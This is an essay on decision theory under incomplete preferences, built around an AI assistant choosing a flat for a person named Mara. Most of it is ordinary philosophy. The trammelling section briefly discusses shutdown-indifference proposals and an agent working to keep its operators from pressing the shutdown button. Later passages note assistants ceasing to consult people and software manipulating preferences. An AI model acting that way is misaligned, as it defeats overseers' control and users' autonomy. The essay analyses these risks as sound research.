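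In *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions* (2011), Nathan Huntley and Matthias Troffaes investigate when this method is safe. The method keeps every continuation that the rule allows, attaches each one to the earlier choices, and applies the rule again to the longer plans. Unlike a sophisticated chooser's backward induction, it doesn't predict later choices. With the landlord's deals, the rule allows both accepting and refusing Deal B at the last step. Adding the two answers to Deal A gives four plans, and the best-on-some rule then removes "neither". The same three plans would remain if the rule were applied once to all four.

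The method works for maximality and best-on-some whenever some technical conditions hold. It doesn't work for the worst-case rule. In the housing office's coin toss, that rule favours Y before the toss but Z in a direct choice, so a worst-case chooser who starts from the last step discards Y and never considers the better plan. Interval dominance doesn't meet the conditions either, but when used step by step it keeps every plan that maximality would allow, and perhaps others, so it can serve as a quick first filter.

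The permissive rules do better than the worst-case rule here, although they did worse on Elga's bets. The difference is that Huntley and Troffaes's method produces a list of acceptable plans, and the assistant still has to carry one out. If it starts on the plan to take only Deal B, it refuses Deal A. But if it then applies the best-on-some rule afresh at Deal B, the rule lets it refuse that deal too. The list protects Mara only if the assistant picks one plan and keeps to it, as a resolute chooser would.

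How a person handles a series of choices also affects what information is worth to them. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that someone with precise probabilities never has reason to avoid free evidence before a decision. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, find that this doesn't hold for imprecise probabilities under the plausible existing decision rules, and they stress that the analysis depends on how a person makes sequential decisions.

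Looking ahead also requires knowing what is coming. Sud accepts that if nobody tells Annie about the second bet, she can refuse both without being irrational, because her loss comes from a lack of information. Landlords and letting agencies rarely announce their offers in advance. An assistant that first hears of Deal B after refusing Deal A has no plan for it and can no longer change its first answer, but it does have a record of that refusal.

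## Remembering past choices and narrowing the interpretations

An assistant that has refused Deal A can use the record of that refusal when Deal B comes up unexpectedly. Refusing Deal A was best for Mara only if her weight on quiet is at least 0.6. If the assistant keeps acting as though her weight is in that range, it will accept Deal B, and Mara won't miss out on both deals. Elga rejects a rule of this kind, while Williams builds a theory of choice around one.

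### Striking out interpretations

Narrowing means that after each choice it makes, the assistant sets aside every interpretation on which another available option was better. It then applies the best-on-some rule again, using only the remaining interpretations.

| Answer to Deal A | Weights that remain | What the assistant may do about Deal B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.6 to 0.8 | Accept it, since it is worth at least 5 |
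| Accept | 0.1 to 0.6 | Accept it (best from 0.4 up) or refuse it (best up to 0.4) |

As under Plan and Sequence, the assistant may still refuse Deal B if it is the first offer it has ever had.

Narrowing also prevents the assistant from making both swaps. Once the assistant has given up X for Y, only the weights up to 0.5 remain. Y is better than the (9, 0) flat at all of these weights, so the assistant keeps Y.

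The assistant can never rule out every interpretation, because it always picks something that is best on one of those remaining. So at the end of the series, at least one weight remains at which every choice was best. Because the values of separate deals such as A and B add up, the whole set of choices is also best at that weight, and no other set is better at every weight.

When one choice affects what a later one offers, narrowing also requires the assistant to judge the first step, at each weight, as if it will go on choosing by that weight. Narrowing then solves the two puzzles that Sud's forward-looking rule could not. Asking for the rent cut on X is best only at weights of at least 0.5, and at those weights X with the cut beats Y at full rent, so the assistant takes the flat whose rent it has lowered. In the game with six doors, opening Door 3 is best only if the probability of q is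 between 1/2 and 2/3, and in that range Door 6 is the only good second pick. Narrowing rules out the other bad pairs in the same way.

### Changing the set without evidence

Elga objects that narrowing makes people change their opinions for no reason. Suppose your probability of rain is so imprecise that you may wear either an uncomfortable rain poncho or a suede jacket that water would ruin. Narrowing makes you confident that it will rain if you choose the poncho, and that it won't if you choose the jacket. But you have learned only what you are wearing. Your choice doesn't affect the weather, and you have no special sense for rain that influences how you dress.

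An assistant that refuses Deal A is in much the same position, because it has learned nothing new about Mara by refusing. The weights from 0.1 to 0.6 fit her behaviour and attitudes as well as they did before. If the assistant removed them from its description of her, it would wrongly say that she determinately prefers X to Y. The next time she gave up some quiet for a shorter walk to the shops, it might mistake this for a lapse.

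The two cases differ because a belief about rain can be wrong, and someone who narrows it arbitrarily will often end up further from the truth. Mara has no true weight, so the assistant can't get her weight wrong by acting on those above 0.6. Preferences can also reasonably change without new evidence, unlike beliefs about the weather. Someone who has no exchange rate between commuting time and green space may just settle on one, as Thoma allows.

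But Mara would be the one settling on it. When the assistant turns down a gate on her behalf, she hasn't settled anything, and may not even know about the offer. So the objection still applies to an assistant that changes its account of Mara to match its own past choices, but not to one that leaves that account alone and keeps a separate list of the interpretations it no longer acts on.

### Choosing at random

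Williams proposes such a list as part of a theory about Alpha, who must decide whether to invest money for Omega before he enters the Cabinet.

Suppose the people who run the Cabinet make Alpha the offer many times, wiping his memory after each answer and sometimes changing the payment Omega will get. Alpha might always invest or never invest, whatever the size of the payment. He might have a threshold and invest only when the payment is above it. Or he might be inconstant, sometimes investing and sometimes refusing the same deal.

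Williams explores the inconstant pattern and sketches a case for it by ruling out the alternatives. If Alpha cares about whether he survives, then never investing treats cases where his survival is unsettled as death, and always investing treats them as survival. Williams argues that a threshold makes sense only for someone who thinks that vague words have hidden sharp boundaries, or that truth comes in degrees in a way that classical logic doesn't allow.

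The best-on-some rule allows Alpha to be inconstant but doesn't make him so, since he could follow the same interpretation every time. Williams therefore adds a rule called Randomize, under which Alpha chooses each act with a probability equal to the share of interpretations that favour it. If half the interpretations favour investing, he should invest with a probability of one half.

The theory doesn't allow hedging. In another of his cases, it is indeterminate whether a patient is still alive. An excellent but expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive, and no treatment is best if the patient is dead. A doctor who merely didn't know whether the patient was alive could sensibly hedge with a cheap, mediocre treatment. But in the indeterminate case, the doctor must, under Randomize, choose arbitrarily between the expensive treatment and none.

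Randomize causes a problem when the broker returns after Alpha has invested. The broker offers to cancel the contract and return half the money, which would pay for a mediocre party worth 5.

| What Alpha does | If he is Omega | If he is not |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the investment | 10 | −90 |
| Invests and keeps the contract | 100 | −100 |
| Invests and then cancels | 5 | −95 |

Cancelling is best if Alpha is not Omega, so it is permissible at that point. But investing and then cancelling leaves him 5 worse off than rejecting the offer would have, whoever Omega is. If he makes each choice at random with even odds, he invests and then cancels in a quarter of cases.

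Williams fixes this by having Alpha keep a record of interpretations, which at first contains all of them. Whenever Alpha does something that is permissible on only some of them, he strikes out the rest and makes his next random choice using only those that remain. Once he has invested, he strikes out the interpretations on which he isn't Omega, so he has no chance of accepting the buyback. His beliefs about who Omega is don't change.

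Suppose equal stretches of Mara's range of weights count equally. The assistant then refuses Deal A with probability 2/7, and if it does, it always accepts Deal B. It accepts Deal A with probability 5/7, which leaves weights from 0.1 to 0.6, and it then accepts Deal B with probability 2/5. Mara therefore always gets at least one deal. She gets Deal B alone with probability 2/7, both deals with probability 2/7, and Deal A alone with probability 3/7.

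If we measure by the exchange rate, her chance of getting Deal A alone drops from 43% to 14%, so the odds depend on the same arbitrary choice of scale as the degrees of truth did.

The random choice also has a drawback that the record doesn't remove. If equal stretches of weight are equally likely to be chosen, Mara's expected gain is 5 − 25w/7, which is about 4.6 at a weight of 0.1 and 2.1 at 0.8. Accepting both deals would give her 5 at every weight, so the assistant's method of picking a pair of answers is dominated, even though it never picks a dominated pair.

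Williams distinguishes choosing at random from choosing to randomise. Someone who takes one of two equally good cupcakes on a whim chooses at random, while someone who tosses a coin to decide chooses to randomise. Alpha may not toss a coin, even if the broker pays him a bonus worth 1 for doing so. The toss would be worth 56 to him if he is Omega, against 100 for investing, and −94 if he isn't, against −90 for rejecting. So the theory allows Alpha to choose at random but not to get the same odds from a coin, which Williams finds intriguing and puzzling.

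This distinction may help Alpha, but it is of little use to someone designing an assistant. A designer who installs Randomize has decided to choose for Mara by lottery, and could instead have had the assistant accept both deals. The best-on-some rule with a running record doesn't require a lottery, and there seems to be no reason to add one for Mara.

### A record, or a change of mind

Commenting on an earlier version of the theory, Adam Elga pointed out a problem that doesn't involve a sure loss. Suppose Alpha can also take a few dollars, worth 1, to put off the decision for five minutes. Waiting leaves all his options open, so he should surely take the money. But if he expects to choose at random later, waiting is like the coin toss. It is worth 56 if he is Omega and −94 if he isn't, so it isn't the best option on either interpretation.

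One answer Williams considers is that Alpha could decide now what he will do after the delay. This deals with the simple case, but ordinary people can't plan for every remote possibility, such as the United Nations voting to withdraw the offer.

Another is to use each interpretation to choose a complete plan for every contingency. Alpha needn't work out or adopt the plan. His current choice only has to fit some plan still on the record, and all of those plans have him waiting now. In effect, this approach values waiting under each interpretation by assuming that Alpha will later follow that interpretation. Waiting is then worth 101 if he is Omega and −89 if he isn't. The same assumption let narrowing solve the rent-cut puzzle. A drawback, according to Williams, is that we normally explain an action by what the person believes and wants at the time, without mentioning a plan that nobody has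 made.

His more ambitious answer, which he calls mind-making, drops the separate record and lets Alpha change his beliefs. It also replies directly to the complaint about changing one's mind without evidence:

1. It is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega, so it is indeterminate what it would be rational for him to do.
2. Alpha assumes that he acts rationally.
3. He observes that he has invested.
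4. So investing was rational, and he can rule out the interpretations on which it wasn't.

On this view, Alpha does have new evidence, which is his own action. He has made up his mind about an unsettled question and knows he did so arbitrarily. Williams is attracted to this view but doesn't want the theory to depend on it.

For an assistant, mind-making looks like the wrong choice. The person in the poncho could use the same reasoning to conclude that it will probably rain, since they dress sensibly and are wearing a poncho. The reasoning is less absurd for Alpha, because no fact about Omega could prove him wrong. But Alpha is deciding how to think about his own survival, whereas an assistant that reasoned this way would infer what another person wants from confidence in its own judgement. The plain record gives Mara the same protection without that inference.

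Sarah Moss focuses on the chooser's state of mind, which she compares to that of someone in a moral dilemma. Someone with a range of probabilities can identify with a precise one, even though nothing about the range requires that one, much as a person torn between two duties can side with one of them. You can also change which probability you identify with, so you might refuse Bet A while identifying with a high probability of H, then come to identify with a low one and refuse Bet B. Under narrowing, you couldn't do this, because your first refusal would still restrict your later choices.

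People do seem to change their minds like this about vague matters. Williams considers someone who is shown a series of colour patches running from red to orange and must say whether each one is red. His model has 99 borderline patches and 100 equally weighted places where red could stop. Shown patch 91 on its own, the person has a 9% chance of calling it red. After calling the first 90 red, they have a 90% chance, because those answers rule out 90 of the 100 stopping points. This captures the pressure people feel to keep saying "red". But people who finally say "not red" tend to go back and withdraw some of their earlier answers, and Williams admits that the record of past answers doesn't explain this.

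Mara is entitled to change her mind in this way, and if she does, the assistant should go along with it. It is less clear that the assistant may switch on its own, since it has no feelings about quiet and convenience. If it favors one in the first deal and the other in the second, Mara loses the 5 points.

### Remembering what was turned down

*There are no coherence theorems* proposes that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it previously turned down. This rule doesn't narrow the interpretations. The post argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can follow it to avoid money pumps without ever acting against a preference it has.

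Remembering past choices prevents the sure loss in the swaps. When the assistant gives up X for Y, it turns down X. It then can't take the (9, 0) flat, because Mara determinately prefers X to that flat. In Peterson's version with the bus service, the assistant turns down X+ and so can't accept X.

The landlord's deals are harder. Ending up with nothing isn't determinately worse than having either deal alone, so if the assistant remembers only the two deals as options, the rule lets it refuse both.

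To close this gap, the assistant has to remember everything each refused offer could have led to. When it refused Deal A, it also gave up the chance of having both deals. Having neither deal is determinately worse than having both, so it must accept Deal B.

A more formal rule, dynamic strong maximality, makes this comparison between whole plans. The assistant first drops any plan if Mara determinately prefers another available plan to it. It also drops a plan if she is indifferent between that plan and one already dropped. The remaining plans are acceptable now. If there are several, the assistant removes any that was less choiceworthy than another of them at an earlier point. After the assistant has refused Deal A, accepting and refusing Deal B are both acceptable. But at the start, having Deal B alone was acceptable and having neither deal was not, so the assistant accepts Deal B.

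When the assistant knows all the offers in advance, this always protects Mara from a dominated result. Suppose it follows a plan that is acceptable at the start. Removing alternatives can't make that plan unacceptable, so it stays acceptable for as long as the assistant can still follow it. Any continuation that was unacceptable at the start then ranks below it.

The result extends to series of choices that include chance events, such as the housing office's coin toss, under three further assumptions. Mara's preferences must stay the same. On each utility function, a plan's value must be the average of the values of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The probability of an event must not depend on what the assistant intends to do afterwards, though this last assumption is unnecessary if the assistant works backwards from the final choice.

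The formal version also avoids a practical problem with the simpler rule. Suppose the assistant turned down X last month, and the only flats left are the (9, 0) flat and an even noisier one with scores of (8, 0). Both are worse than X at every weight, so the simpler rule forbids both and leaves Mara without a home. Dynamic strong maximality uses past choices only to choose between plans that are acceptable now, so it requires the assistant to take the (9, 0) flat.

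Both of these rules are more permissive than narrowing. Suppose the assistant has exchanged X for Y and someone unexpectedly offers a flat with scores of (9, 0.5). The flat is better than X at weights below 1/3, so it isn't determinately worse, and the assistant may take it under either rule. Yet the flat is never the best of the three, because a lottery that gives X nine times in ten and Y otherwise is worth 8w + 1, which is more than the flat's 8.5w + 0.5 at every admissible weight. Narrowing rules the flat out because the first swap leaves only weights up to 0.5, where Y is better than the flat.

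### How early choices bind later ones

Narrowing is stricter because it lets one choice affect all the others. Suppose the assistant refuses Deal A, and when the lease ends it has to choose between X and Y for a year. X is better at every remaining weight, from 0.6 to 0.8, so refusing a deal about five months of using a gate has also decided where Mara will live for the next twelve months.

She doesn't need this to avoid a dominated series. Refusing Deal A and then taking Y for a year is not determinately worse than any other combination, because each alternative is better only at some weights. Accepting the deal and taking Y is better below 0.6, refusing it and taking X is better above 0.5, and accepting it and taking X is better above about 0.49.

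| | Narrowing | Turned-down options, each deal taken alone | Dynamic strong maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the assistant swap X for Y and then take the (9, 0) flat? | No | No | No |
| May it refuse both deals? | No | Yes | No |
| After refusing Deal A, may it take Y for a year? | No | Yes | Yes |

Even a trivial choice can restrict later ones. Suppose the landlord offers 0.03 points of quiet in exchange for 0.07 points of convenience before Deal A. This is the same offer that caused trouble for Sud's rule when it came last. If the assistant accepts, only the weights from 0.7 to 0.8 remain, so it must refuse Deal A. A letting agency that knew how the assistant breaks ties could therefore start with a worthless offer to steer it towards a flat that was hard to let.

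If each new offer splits the remaining range in half, seven answers narrow it to less than 0.006 wide. The assistant will then trade quiet for convenience at almost exactly one rate, as it would under the strict rules that Elga criticised. That rate will depend on which offers arrived first and how the assistant happened to answer them, rather than on a midpoint.

Philosophers and AI researchers call this trammelling. An agent starts with gaps in its preferences, and repeated choices reduce what it may do until it acts as if the gaps had closed. Dynamic strong maximality causes less trammelling but doesn't rule it out. If the assistant has given up X+ for Y and then unexpectedly gets an offer of X, it has to keep Y, however often the offer is repeated. An observer might conclude that Mara prefers Y to X. But the assistant may still accept a flat in X's building with two bus services, so only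 part of the gap has closed.

Trammelling matters in AI safety because of a proposal for making AI agents willing to shut down. The proposal is to give the agent no preference between its operators pressing the shutdown button and not pressing it, so that it won't spend resources on influencing them. Defenders of dynamic strong maximality argue that following one acceptable plan doesn't create a preference for it. A mule that can't compare hay with water will still walk towards one of them, and anyone watching can soon predict which, but the mule hasn't come to prefer it. Critics reply that operators need to know what the agent will do. If it has settled on a plan in which nobody presses the button, and it works to keep things that way, the fact that other plans were once acceptable doesn't help the operators.

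The mule example is a fair answer to the charge that the rule changes what the agent prefers, but the critics are right that the example doesn't settle how the agent will behave. Mara's preferences likewise remain as indeterminate as before, but the assistant increasingly acts as if they were determinate.

There is a formal limit on how far this narrowing can go when offers come as a surprise. If the options fall into groups, so that Mara can compare any two options within a group but none from different groups, the assistant will always remain free to choose between the best options in each group. Mara has no such guarantee, because her flats don't fall into groups like these. She determinately prefers the (10, 9) flat to both X and Y, which would put all three in one group, yet she can't rank X against Y.

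### When the record is lost

All these rules fail if the assistant forgets its past choices. Suppose it chooses by Randomize, counting equal ranges of weight equally, and loses its record between the two deals. It refuses Deal A with probability 2/7 and Deal B with probability 3/7, so Mara gets neither about 12% of the time. Over ten such pairs, the chance of this happening at least once is about 73%. Wiping Alpha's memory was a harmless test of whether he was inconstant, but software that starts each session afresh routinely loses its memory.

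Two assistants who work at the same time have a similar problem. If one is deciding on Deal A while the other is deciding on Deal B, neither has an earlier refusal to look up. They could share a record and take turns, or agree beforehand to use a single admissible weight. With a weight of 0.5, for example, each would accept its deal without consulting the other. Agreeing on a weight requires almost no memory, but it settles every future trade-off at once, while a running record lets them leave a question open until they get an offer that depends on it.

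For Mara, narrowing requires a record of only a lower and an upper limit on her weight. Dynamic strong maximality requires much more, including the offers the assistant refused and what each could have led to. But the shorter record is easier to misread, because a colleague who takes over the file and finds only "0.6 to 0.8" may think that somebody has learned this about Mara. The note therefore has to label these as the weights the assistant has been acting on, and distinguish them from the range that her behaviour and attitudes support.

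Keeping the two ranges apart also helps if real evidence appears later. Suppose the assistant has refused Deal A and then learns that the roadworks had distorted Mara's judgement, so her weight is at most 0.4. No weight fits both this discovery and the record. The assistant should follow the evidence instead of the record and refuse Deal B, which can't benefit her at those weights. She ends up with neither deal, but only because the evidence came too late for the assistant to accept Deal A.

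### What the assistant's choices can settle

Williams thinks mind-making suits cases where the law is indeterminate. A judge has to decide such a case one way or the other, and the legal system gives the judge the authority to do so. Mara has also given her assistant some authority by asking it to find her a flat. If nothing makes X better than Y, the assistant may pick one of them.

It doesn't follow that the assistant may decide what she prefers. After refusing Deal A, it has good reason to accept Deal B, because otherwise she would miss a gain that is certain at every weight. It has no such reason to put her in a quiet flat the following year, and telling her that she likes quiet flats would be misleading.

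The assistant's choices can also affect the evidence. If it puts Mara in X, she may spend more evenings at home because the shops are far away. If it learns from her behaviour, it could take those evenings as a sign that she values quiet and raise the lower limit on her weight, even though she stayed home because of its own arbitrary choice. To prevent this, it needs to record which of her habits began after a choice it made for her, and she needs to be able to see and cancel that record.

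## Asking the person, and what differs when one chooses for someone else

Mara may be able to settle what she prefers, though the assistant's choices can't settle it for her. If the assistant can reach her before Friday, it can describe X and Y and ask which she wants. If she says "X", the assistant should sign for X, but it still has to work out what her answer means for the next choice it makes for her.

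In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2026) gives the example of someone who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona. They may have preferred Lisbon all along. They may have had no preference and picked Lisbon arbitrarily. Or they may have had no preference at first, thought it over, and come to prefer Lisbon. A system that learns only from choices gets the same data in each case.

### What an answer can do

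| What Mara did when she said "X" | What follows about her earlier preferences | What the assistant may assume from now on |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a preference she already had | Her weight was above 0.5 all along | Her weight is above 0.5 |
| Made up her mind | Nothing | Her weight is above 0.5, unless she changes her mind |
| Picked a flat arbitrarily | Nothing | She has chosen this flat |

The assistant learns something that was true of Mara before it asked only if she is reporting a preference she already had. Such a report would show, for instance, that she made a mistake after the week of late trains, when she refused to give up 4 units of convenience for 6 of quiet. If she has only now made up her mind, it is still indeterminate whether that refusal was a mistake. If she picked arbitrarily, every weight from 0.1 to 0.8 remains admissible, and her answer is no reason to find her another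 quiet flat next year.

People often form preferences while answering. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, cites work by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showing that people answer equivalent questions in systematically different ways, depending on whether they have to choose between things or price them. Goodman also cites a study in which making a choice changed infants' preferences, much as it does adults'. So if Mara says "X" again next month, this doesn't show that she preferred X before the assistant asked. She may have come to like quiet because she chose it.

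The assistant can learn more by asking the question in different ways. If Mara chooses X but would pay more rent for Y, she probably had no settled preference to report. The assistant can also ask at different times. Thoma describes a flat-hunter who chooses one flat after an annoying commute and another when the estate agent's office has beautiful pictures of nature on the walls. If Mara's answer depends on things like these, and she agrees they are irrelevant, the assistant shouldn't treat any one answer as a report of a settled preference.

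It is harder to tell a newly formed preference from an arbitrary pick. The assistant could ask Mara whether it should choose the same way next time, which she can answer without a theory of her own preferences.

### Authority without evidence

If Mara picks flat X arbitrarily, her pick is not evidence that X is better for her. It still counts for more than a coin toss by the assistant, because she will live there and the assistant is acting on her behalf. The assistant can follow her instruction without believing that X is better, but the instruction covers only this flat.

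Making up her mind also affects later choices. Goodman defends Ruth Chang's view that committing to an option creates a new reason to choose it, and contrasts committing with drifting, which means choosing an option intentionally without standing behind it. If Mara commits to a quiet life, the assistant has a reason to look for quiet flats in future, which it wouldn't have if she had drifted into X.

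You could accept this distinction without agreeing that the will creates reasons. Deciding what to care about changes a person's attitudes, so some interpretations that used to fit the person no longer do.

Thoma adds that a decision may not remove all the indeterminacy. If Mara changes how much she cares about quiet, her interests become more precise. But she might just settle on an exchange rate so that her choices are consistent, while her underlying desires stay as vague as before. Which flat is better for her could then still be indeterminate. The assistant should use the rate she adopted, but it shouldn't claim to have discovered what was good for her.

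An assistant that can create preferences in Mara could also manipulate her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when preferences change through drift or an act of will, the new ones may be no better informed than the old. They warn that a system which optimises for a person's current preferences may shift those preferences in undesirable ways. A letting agency that wants to fill X could have its software put the question to Mara during a week of roadworks. The software wouldn't have to lie to her, and once she came to prefer X, it could truthfully report that she was satisfied.

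### When asking pays

The value of asking is easiest to calculate when the person has a settled preference that the assistant doesn't know. AI researchers model this situation as an assistance game. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon analyse a version in which the person first tells the assistant some of their preferences. The assistant then considers a change. It can make it at once, do nothing, or defer, which means proposing the change and letting the person accept or reject it.

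Suppose Mara lives in Y and the assistant could move her to X. She has a settled weight, which the assistant thinks is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.8.

| What the assistant does | Value if w = 0.1 | Value if w = 0.8 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts, moving her to X | 1 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Does nothing, leaving her in Y | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Defers, and she chooses correctly | 9 | 8 | 8.5 |

Deferring is worth 3 more than doing nothing, because Mara knows her weight and the assistant doesn't. If she chooses the wrong flat with probability e, deferring is worth 8.5 − 7e, which is still better than doing nothing if e is below about 43%.

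Now suppose the assistant has fitted a model to her past choices and treats the resulting weight, 0.48, as certain. At that weight Y is worth 5.2 and X 4.8. Asking can't improve on leaving her in Y, and she might choose X by mistake, so the assistant won't ask, even if its certainty is unjustified.

Benavoli and colleagues prove this in general. If the person never makes mistakes, deferring is always at least as good as the other two options. If the person makes random mistakes, deferring is never optimal for an assistant that is certain of their preferences. An uncertain assistant should defer when the benefit of the person's knowledge outweighs the likely harm from their mistakes.

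They also ran 1,000 simulations. In each one, they generated a random utility function and 30 noisy preferences based on it, then calculated the assistant's best action using four methods of learning from those preferences. One method produced only a point estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, and the assistant never deferred when using it. The other three represented uncertainty with different degrees of accuracy but led to fairly similar decisions. The point-estimate result follows from the proof. The other results are more informative, because they suggest that even a rough representation of uncertainty is much better than none. But every simulated person had a single settled utility function, so the simulations don't cover someone like Mara.

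Asking also takes up the person's time. When Benavoli and colleagues add a penalty for each message, an assistant that is certain never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes. An uncertain one defers only if the expected benefit is at least as large as the penalty. They advise people who want to stay in control not to penalise the assistant for asking. But if questions take up Mara's time, an assistant that isn't penalised for asking will ask too many.

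### When the person can't rank the options

Benavoli and colleagues then consider a person with two utility functions and no fixed way to weigh them against each other. For Mara, one could measure quiet and the other convenience. If someone forces her to choose between flats she can't rank, she has to use some weight, which may differ slightly each time.

Suppose these weights average 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She then chooses X over Y about 31% of the time. But she chooses the (10, 9) flat over Y almost every time, because she prefers it whenever the weight is above 1/11.

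A learner that assumes she has one utility function will conclude that she prefers Y to X and mistakenly chooses X nearly a third of the time. The paper proves more generally that, when the weight varies only a little, the person's choices look like those of someone who has a single utility function, an average of the two, and makes random mistakes. The apparent mistakes are more common when the two functions conflict.

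Mara hasn't made any mistakes, but because she was forced to answer hard questions, a learner with a point estimate will now treat her as unreliable. By the earlier result, it will never defer to her, so it has a reason to stop consulting her.

The proposed remedy is to let people report that they can't rank two options. The assistant then tracks several utility functions and compares its actions only by dominance. A further assumption is that the person keeps the status quo unless the change is better. Under these conditions, deferring to a person who makes no mistakes is "never dominated".

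Benavoli and colleagues consider this result essentially equivalent to their result for a single utility function, but it is weaker. An optimal action is at least as good as every alternative, whereas an action is undominated as long as no alternative is better on every utility function. Suppose Mara lives in Y and the assistant knows she can't rank it against X. If the assistant defers or does nothing, she stays in Y, with scores of (0, 10). If it acts, she gets X, with scores of (10, 0). None of these three options is dominated, so the result gives the assistant no reason to ask Mara before moving her to X.

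According to the paper, the assistant stays undecided and takes no action. But taking no action was already one of the three options, and it leaves Mara in Y. So we still need a rule for which undominated actions are permissible, and here both maximality and best-on-some permit all three options.

This changes if asking is even slightly inconvenient. If Mara will keep Y whenever she is torn, asking her achieves nothing, so the inconvenience makes it worse than doing nothing at every weight. If she would pick arbitrarily instead, asking is like holding a lottery between the flats, which the assistant could do without bothering her. Once the assistant knows that her preferences are indeterminate, it can't justify asking on the grounds that she will probably get a better flat. It has to justify asking on the grounds that the decision is hers to make, or that being asked may help her make up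 her mind. These are good reasons to ask her where she wants to live, but much weaker reasons to ask about something minor, such as which doormat she wants.

### Delay and the status quo

Handing choices back to the person served doesn't prevent a sure loss if the assistant hands them back one at a time. If the assistant puts the landlord's two deals to Mara separately, and she keeps the status quo whenever she is torn, she turns down both. The seemingly cautious rule of keeping things as they are unless a change is clearly better has the same result, as does Nicolas Espinoza's advice on swaps.

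The assistant should therefore tell her about both deals together. Because she determinately prefers both to neither, it only needs to ask whether she would rather have just one. If it hears about Deal B after she has refused Deal A, it should remind her of that refusal and explain that refusing again would leave her with neither deal.

Waiting for an answer can also leave the person worse off. Suppose Mara lives in a flat with scores of (4, 4), both X and Y are available, and she is travelling. If the assistant waits, there is a chance r that it will lose both flats. If she has a settled weight, equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.8, and will answer correctly, waiting is worth 8.5 − 4.5r. Signing for Y now is worth 5.5, so the assistant should wait unless r is above two-thirds. But if she has no settled weight and would in effect toss a coin, waiting is worth 5 − r at every weight, whereas the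 assistant could toss the coin now and get her 5.

Wang makes a similar point about self-driving cars. A car may face many hard choices about how to share risk among the people on the road. Handing all these choices back to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and could be dangerous.

For choices like these, the assistant has to ask in advance. Mara may have no preference between X and Y but a clear view about what the assistant should do in that case. She could tell it to toss a coin, leave things as they are, or ring her sister.

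### Recognising a hard choice

To know when to ask, the assistant has to recognise that a choice is hard, and many systems can't represent this. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), Eckersley proposed giving AI systems partially ordered objectives, which let a system rank one outcome above another, rank them equally, or leave them unranked.

The proposal came from population ethics, where plausible principles can rank outcomes in a circle. Suppose three principles imply that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. No utility function can satisfy all three. Eckersley proves that at least two of the comparisons in such a circle must be left open. If only A and C were left unranked, the first two principles would still imply that A is better than C.

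Some systems already let people say that they didn't know which option was better, or that they were indifferent. Designers treated "don't know" as no information and "indifferent" as a sign that the options were about equally good. Eckersley argued that people sometimes mean instead that they are torn between objectives they can't trade off.

Eckersley lists six things the system could then do and considers none of them ideal: doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random, searching for a clearly better option, treating the options as equally good, and doing research to break the tie. More searching could find Mara something like the (10, 9) flat, which she determinately prefers to both X and Y. Treating X and Y as equally good would be a mistake, because the smallest improvement to either would then decide where she lives.

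In a paper on the programme of the 2026 FAccT conference, Wang calls the difficulty of recognising hard choices the Identification Problem. Engineers often handle several objectives by adding them up with fixed weights, as a self-driving car's planning software does with safety, comfort and progress. A weighted sum is a single utility function, so it can't represent two options as incomparable.

Or they can compute a Pareto front, the set of options that can't improve on one objective without doing worse on another. Researchers studying liver transplants used this method to compare hundreds of policies for distributing organs, and left policymakers to choose among those on the front. Options on the front can still be comparable. In Mara's case, Y and the (10, 9) flat are both on the front because Y is slightly more convenient, but she determinately prefers the (10, 9) flat. She could also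 value two options on the front equally.

Wang suggests instead using an ensemble of models, each with its own precise weights, and treating a choice as hard when the models disagree. This is very close to using a set of admissible interpretations. The proposal is conceptual, and Wang doesn't test it.

For Mara, two models with weights of 0.1 and 0.8 are enough to compare any two flats. The difference in value between two flats changes at a constant rate as w rises, so a flat that is better at both ends of the range is better throughout. But they aren't enough for longer lists. Y ranks first in one model and X in the other, so the (6, 6) flat ranks first in neither, although it does at weights in the middle of her range.

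Each model in the ensemble also has to be a permissible way of weighing the objectives, as Wang intends, and not a guess at the correct one. The models would disagree in the same way if Mara had a settled weight that nobody had measured, so designers have to decide whether the person has one before they build the ensemble.

One could instead train a system on examples that people have labelled as incomparable. Wang doubts that this would work, because most people don't distinguish incomparability from indifference or uncertainty, and a few experts who do wouldn't represent everyone else. The remedy in the assistance game has the same problem, since it relies on people reporting incomparability correctly. Follow-up questions about small improvements would help somewhat, because they can rule out indifference but not uncertainty.

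Experiments on language models have mostly not tested whether the models can identify options as incomparable. According to Wang, studies that compare models' choices with economic theory assume that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent. Studies of moral dilemmas look at which value the model favors. Work on when models should use discretion treats a case as open if principles conflict, which also doesn't distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones. Wang concludes that no study has shown a language model identifying options as incomparable.

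Wang also argues that a language model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona is only playing the part of a decision-maker, since it has no stake in the holiday. That may be true, but it makes little difference to the person served, because if software signs a lease for X, Mara has to live there.

### Whether a machine may settle a hard choice

Wang thinks an assistant that can recognise hard choices would still face a Resolution Problem. Resolving a hard choice, in Wang's sense, means going from having no preference to having one through deliberation, without learning new facts. People do this by reconsidering their aims. Wang argues that no known technology lets AI systems change their objectives in a comparable way. Some systems can modify their own reward models, but only within a framework that humans designed for human purposes.

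Goodman reaches a stronger conclusion, that AI can't and shouldn't resolve hard choices. Goodman first argues that machine learning needs an objective function that reduces everything to one number, while options on a par don't fit on a single scale. Partially ordered objectives and ensembles weaken this argument because they can represent such options, though representing a hard choice doesn't resolve it.

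The second part concerns responsibility. Goodman gives the example of an algorithm that recommends job candidates, whose designers have to choose among more than twenty definitions of fairness, many of which conflict. Goodman argues that only people can commit to one of them, and that leaving the decision to a machine would be unconscionable. This is persuasive for a decision about what an institution stands for, but less so for hard choices in general. Goodman accepts that hard choices can be as small as choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet, and a person gives up nothing important by letting software make that choice.

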